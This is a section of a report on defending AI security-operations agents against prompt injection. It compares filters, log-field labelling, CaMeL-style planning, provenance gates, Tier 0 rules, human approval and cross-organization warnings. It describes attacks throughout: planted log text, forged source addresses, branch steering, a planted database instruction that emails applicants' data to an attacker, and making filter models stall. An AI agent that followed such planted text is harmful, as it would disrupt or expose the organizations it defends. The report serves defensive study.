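A defence can make agents fail less often on average and still leave one text that fools nearly all of them. Suppose the 120 agents in the earlier example all use the same filter, which catches 95% of hostile texts. The average attack then causes about one failure instead of 24. But an attacker with a copy of the filter can reword the text until a version passes, which takes 20 tries on average, and that version passes the filter on all 120 agents.

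To remove the weakness, a defence must make some harmful result impossible, whatever text the agent reads. The defences that come closest use ordinary program code, whose decisions don't depend on how the text is worded.

| Defence | What no text can do, if the defence works as designed | What one text may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Filter hostile text | No firm limit | Anything, once a version passes |
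| Replace outsiders' text with labels | Influence the agent through the fields covered | Arrive by another route |
| Plan before reading | Add a step to the plan | Give a false reason for a step already in it |
| Check the source of each detail | Insert a made-up target | Get a real but innocent target blocked |
| Protect essential machines by rule | Get a listed machine isolated | Get unlisted machines isolated |

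### Why filters aren't enough

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in the NCSC's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection. The article warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword a text in endless ways, and recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

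Test results support this advice. In *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026), a first layer of fixed rules caught only 3 of 20 texts planted in security logs. Shah concludes that scanning the input fails because the log format disguises the attack. Shah also concludes that checking the agent's proposed commands works somewhat better, because dangerous commands often contain recognizable patterns. Checking commands helps less in a SOC, because the command to isolate an infected laptop looks just like the one to isolate a healthy server.

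David C also repeats a rule from an online discussion that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. If applied strictly, the rule would stop an agent from taking any response action after reading a stranger's log entry. The designs below are meant to let the agent act after reading such text.

### Replacing outsiders' text with labels

Pasquini and colleagues built a defence called AIOpsShield for the fault-repair agents they had attacked. Before the agent goes into service, a program sends a unique marker to every page and form it can find in the organization's application. It then searches the logs for the marker to find the fields an outsider can write to. A language model writes a template for each type of log entry, separating those fields from the system's own. This stage uses no text from real visitors, so an attacker can't manipulate the templates.

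When the agent later requests a log, AIOpsShield replaces each value that came from an outsider with a label such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can see that one username caused 40 errors without reading the username. Human operators can still read the original values.

The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, and none succeeded. They didn't design new attacks to get round it.

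AIOpsShield appeared to reduce an agent's performance only slightly on ordinary fault-finding tasks, from 18 successes in 36 runs to 17. But the agent failed every run of five of the 12 tasks with or without it, so those tasks couldn't reveal a loss. The faults were also configuration mistakes, such as a wrong network port, which visitors' text wouldn't help to explain.

Text written by visitors matters much more in a SOC. *StateFence* (2026) points out that a string an agent could safely leave out of a summary may be an indicator that the investigation needs. For example, a distinctive user-agent string might be the only link between two intrusions.

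AIOpsShield removes the shared weakness for the fields it covers. It can miss a field or fail on entries with no regular structure, and it does not protect against text that arrives through a compromised tool. The gaps will probably differ if each organization makes its own templates, but a vendor that supplied one set for a popular web server would give all its customers the same gaps.

### Planning before reading

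Another approach lets a model read the attacker's text but gives that model no power to act. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses two models. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted data and answers questions about it, but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program.

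In a SOC, the plan might be to fetch an alert, ask the quarantined model whether the machine's records show an infection, and isolate the machine if the answer is yes. If an attacker had written an instruction in those records to block the DNS server too, it would have no effect, because the planning model never reads the records and the plan has no step that blocks a server.

CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against a policy before using a tool, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026). *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, while completing about as many tasks.

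#### False evidence can still choose the branch

The attacker can't add a step to the SOC plan but can still influence the quarantined model's answer. If forged records lead that model to report that the login server is infected, the program follows the plan and isolates the server.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. They showed that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could send the agent down a harmful branch of its own plan, an attack they call branch steering. As defences, they tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code and asking an independent model to confirm what the first one saw. They regard these checks as probabilistic, unlike CaMeL's guarantee that no text can add a step to the plan.

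*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes limiting each branch to outcomes the user has authorized, for example by fixing which websites it may contact. This is harder to apply to a defensive agent, because its owner has authorized it to isolate infected machines and the attacker is lying about which machines are infected. A policy could forbid any isolation that depends on an outsider's text, but much of the evidence in a SOC comes from outsiders, so the agent could rarely act.

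Planning in advance also makes agents less capable. Foerster and colleagues' system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in AgentDojo, because the planner had to anticipate whatever might appear on the screen. Security investigations are similarly hard to plan in advance because each step depends on what the previous one found.

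#### When one agent instructs another

The guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. One agent fetched the data, and a second summarized it and asked a third to send the summary to a colleague. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted, including the planted instruction, and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

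Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In the paper's tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The gap that per-agent CaMeL leaves between agents therefore mattered little in the standard tests, but an attacker who knew about it could target it. SOC products that divide an investigation among several agents need this kind of separation, as Tenet's attack through Sentry's agent showed.

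### Checking the source of each detail

Nguyen's provenance-bound gating applies the check when the agent acts. Every argument of a privileged action, such as the address to block, must come from a trusted field that a parser has extracted, not from the model's free-text reasoning, which an attacker's text may have influenced. This stopped all three of the hijacks described earlier. No attack succeeded in the eight scenarios, but that result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 37%.

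The check on whether a request can be trusted has to be outside the model. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) rejects showing the model where each piece of data came from and asking it to refuse untrusted requests. This is partly because, in tests of a different kind of attack, attackers who adapted to such defences beat them at least 90% of the time. The paper instead uses separate software that refuses any action whose origins it can't establish.

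A field can be parsed correctly and still contain false data. Suppose an attacker sends hostile-looking packets with a forged source address that belongs to the company's payment provider. The firewall records the address in its source field, and the parser extracts it correctly. The agent concludes that the address is attacking the company and proposes blocking it. The gate confirms that the address came from the source field and allows the block, so the company can no longer take payments.

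The gate worked correctly in this example, since it checks the route a value took and not whether the value is true. The company would need another check, such as blocking only addresses that have completed a two-way connection, which a sender using a false address usually can't do.

An attacker might also get the agent to choose a genuine value for a bad reason. The gateway's address probably appears in many trusted fields, so a defence that checks only where the address came from might let the agent block the gateway. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore requires separate authority for the value, the choice of fields and the decision to act. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) sets a minimum level of trust for each argument. Under this scheme, an outsider's words could appear in the description of an incident but couldn't determine which machine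 the agent isolates.

Under the looser rule in *PocketAgents* (2026), a defensive agent may request only actions on an approved list, and only against something that appears in the records it was given. This would stop an agent from blocking an address that exists only in its own mistaken reasoning, but it could still let an agent block the login server, which appears in many records. The experiment didn't test prompt injection.

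### Protecting essential machines by rule

Addington's Agent-Lock includes a rule for an organization's most important systems, such as the domain controller, which the organization labels "Tier 0". If the agent proposes a disruptive action against one of these systems, separate software blocks it regardless of the evidence.

Addington proves that no planted log entry can get round this rule. The text can change what the agent proposes, but the software checks only the type of action and the target's label, and the text can't change the label or the rule. Every disruptive action against a Tier 0 system therefore gets the same decision, whatever the agent has read.

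The proof relies on three assumptions:

- The Tier 0 labels are correct. The software treats an unknown machine as Tier 0 to be safe.
- The security tools do only what the software has allowed, with no side effects.
- The attacker can manipulate at most one log record per decision and can't change the software or the list of labels.

The proof of this rule needs only the second half of that assumption, not the limit of one record, so it would work equally well if the attacker had written a hundred records. That makes the rule particularly useful against a shared trigger, because the attacker gains nothing by rewording or repeating the text.

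The first assumption is the hardest to meet. Organizations often have incomplete lists of their machines, and a server can become essential without anyone updating its label. Treating unknown machines as Tier 0 helps inside the network, but it doesn't make sense for outside addresses, because an attacker's address is usually unknown too. A company would instead have to list the outside services it depends on.

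#### The test

Addington ran each of the 50 incidents described earlier five times. Only five of them contained forged logs.

| Result | Agent alone | Agent with a fixed output format | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to real threats | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong actions on unusual but low-risk activity | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong actions on planted instructions or forged logs | 22% | 18% | 0% |

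Requiring a fixed format helped only a little, since a harmful action can still fit the format. Agent-Lock blocked all the wrong actions, but also 6% of valid ones.

Five incidents are too few to show that Agent-Lock stops forged evidence in general. Even if they were a random sample and the system handled all five correctly, the true failure rate could be as high as 52%. Repeating each incident five times doesn't help much, because the forged evidence stays the same. The proof is stronger evidence than the test, but it covers only Tier 0 systems.

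Agent-Lock also scores how trustworthy each source of evidence is, but this scoring is less secure than the Tier 0 rule. In Addington's published sample code, the check reads the source's name from a form that the agent fills in. The code doesn't verify the name, so a misled agent might name a trusted source.

#### Why laptops remain exposed

A laptop isn't a Tier 0 system, because an organization can usually manage without one, but it may not be able to manage if it loses them all. If a text convinces an agent that every laptop in a hospital is infected, the Tier 0 rule allows the agent to isolate each one, and isolating them all leaves the staff unable to read patients' records.

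Labelling all laptops as Tier 0 would protect them but would also stop the agent from doing its most common job. Agent-Lock instead caps how many disruptive actions an agent may take in a given period, but Addington's experiment tested only checks on individual actions. The cap also applies separately in each organization, so one text could still cause agents to isolate a few laptops at each of a thousand companies.

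### What human approval can catch

Official guidance relies heavily on human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends human approval for any high-impact action and says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs it.

Approval works better if the person sees the action itself instead of the agent's description of it. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes this for agents that use web pages. Before an action that may be irreversible, separate software reads the true destination from the page. If a button labelled "Continue" would send data to an attacker's site, the person sees the site's name.

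A card can describe an action accurately even when the diagnosis behind it is false, though. If it reads "isolate the login server", an analyst who wrongly believes the server is infected would approve it. Pasquini and colleagues designed their harmful repairs to pass this kind of review. A more useful card would show what depends on the server and which evidence an outsider could have written. The analyst could then ask for a record that the attacker couldn't have forged.

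Analysts at different organizations may also make the same mistake, since they would be reading similar recommendations based on the same text. But they would probably take different amounts of time to approve those recommendations, which gives others a chance to raise the alarm.

### Defences across many organizations

The defences described so far work inside one organization. Others rely on the same trigger reaching many organizations, and there is less evidence for them. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative unless they come from a cited test.

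#### Requiring two models to agree

Spreading different models across organizations does little if some of those models are easy to fool. Using different models works better within one organization, if two of them must both approve an action. Even if the two have similar weaknesses, attacks can't fool both more often than they fool the stronger one.

In Shah's tests, GPT-4o issued the planted command in 52.5% of trials and Kimi K2.5 in 11.9%. If half of all organizations used each model, the average failure rate would be about 32%. If every organization required both models to agree on a command before running it, the rate would be at most 11.9%.

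Adding a second model lowers the failure rate but doesn't set a firm limit on it, because an attacker could still look for a text that fools both models. The second model should also get its evidence separately where possible, since it may repeat the first model's mistake if it only reads that model's summary.

#### Staggered action

Suppose a text fools all 120 identical agents at the same moment. If each agent waits a random time of up to an hour before acting, and the vendor notices the problem after 15 minutes and stops the rest, about 30 organizations are harmed instead of 120. If nobody notices, all 120 are still harmed, but later.

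During a real attack, the delay gives the intruder time to spread. The average wait would be 30 minutes, and CrowdStrike puts the average time an intruder takes to spread to another machine at 29 minutes. Staggering therefore makes sense mainly for essential servers, where a wrong isolation does the most damage. An agent could isolate an ordinary laptop immediately, with the isolation expiring unless somebody confirms it.

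#### Warnings between organizations

A vendor can see patterns across its customers that no single customer can see. In the earlier example, independent agents at 1,000 organizations made an average of one harmful error a day in total. Three or more errors in the same hour would happen by chance about once in ten years, so a text that caused 24 in an hour would stand out immediately.

The vendor won't know at first which isolations are errors. A fast-spreading worm would also make many agents isolate machines within an hour, and pausing the agents would then help the worm. The vendor would have to look at the evidence behind the isolations. A pause is probably right if they all depend on the same odd sentence in an email or a log, but probably wrong if different machines' own records independently show an infection.

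David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their texts, so failed attempts to use a tool may reveal an attack before it causes harm. A rule that stops an agent from isolating a login server also produces a record of the attempt. If ten companies record the same blocked attempt, the vendor can warn its other customers. Rewording the text doesn't hide the blocked actions, so the vendor can still compare them across companies.

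The UK plans to share such information nationally. *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the NCSC announced a roadmap for Cyber Shield, which would combine greater intelligence sharing with AI agents that protect government networks and critical infrastructure.

#### When a model refuses

An agent that stalls does the least harm if the system records the item as "not analysed" and passes it on, instead of treating the refusal as a clean result. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and that systems keep partly working when one component fails.

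Referring every refusal to a person could fail during a mass attack, because one text might fill every customer's review queue at once. Cohen's tests suggest that a model from another company can handle some of these cases. Ordinary detection rules can handle others.

Switching to a backup model creates its own risk. An attacker could combine text that stalls the main model with an instruction that a weaker backup is likely to follow. The backup should therefore be able to analyse the item but not take response actions.

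### What if everyone uses the same defence?

A filter that every organization uses becomes a shared weakness, as in the opening example. If the filter is a language model, an attacker may also be able to stall it. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes attacks that make such a filter reason for a very long time while the agent waits for its decision.

Fixed rules can also have shared faults. If a vendor's gate relies on a field that outsiders can forge, every customer using that gate has the same weakness. But engineers can read a rule, list what it allows and sometimes prove that it has no exceptions, which they can't do for a model that recognizes suspicious text. A rule can also use local information. Two companies may run the same Agent-Lock software with different lists of essential machines, so a mistake in one list doesn't affect the other company.

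teiss' *NCSC unveils AI-powered 'Cyber Shield' initiative for UK cyber defence* reports that organizations could deploy standardized "blue" agents for defence. Cyber Shield would therefore have both the risk and the benefit of standardization discussed earlier. It would be safer if the agents shared their rules and warnings but used different models, and if the operator released changes in stages.

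### Slower agents are easier to suppress

Almost every defence against over-response makes real attacks easier to miss. If two models each independently miss 10% of real attacks, a system that responds only when both agree misses 19%. An intruder can also prevent a response by misleading just one of them.

The Tier 0 rule has a more serious version of the same problem. Intruders often want control of the domain controller, and the rule prevents the agent from isolating it even when the evidence is genuine. In Addington's published procedure, the software calls a person when it escalates an action, but when it blocks one, it only records the decision and returns an error to the agent. For essential servers, blocking the action and immediately calling someone would be safer.

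One way to decide when an agent should act alone is to compare the harm from each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the machine is really infected, *D* the harm from waiting if it is, and *W* the harm from isolating it if it isn't. Acting immediately is better when:

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

If *W* is 1 and *D* is 50 for a laptop, the agent should act when the chance of an infection is above 2%. For a login server with *W* at 1,000 and *D* at 500, it should act only when that chance is above 67%. A single threshold for all machines would therefore be wrong for most of them.

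An attacker can raise the agent's estimate of *p* with false evidence to cause an over-response, or lower it with reassuring text to suppress a warranted response. A higher threshold makes the first attack harder but the second easier. That trade-off is reasonable for essential machines when defending against a mass attack, because suppression requires a separate intrusion at each victim. It is less attractive to a company that mainly fears a skilled intruder.

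Official advice reflects both concerns. The six agencies' guidance of May 1, 2026 recommends using AI agents only for low-risk tasks and putting reversibility ahead of efficiency. Later that month, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended more automation in its guidance on AI in cyber defence, because attackers are getting faster. NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence*, which presents the same guidance, calls human oversight essential. By August, Britain's NCSC was urging organizations to have an emergency shutdown for their agents, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. A shutdown would limit a mass over-response, but a company that uses it needs enough analysts to take over the agents' work.

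A company that sets its thresholds by its own losses will probably let its agents act too readily, because it will estimate *W* from an ordinary outage, when outside specialists are available. After a shared trigger, hundreds of other companies would need the same specialists, so each wrong isolation would last longer and cost more.
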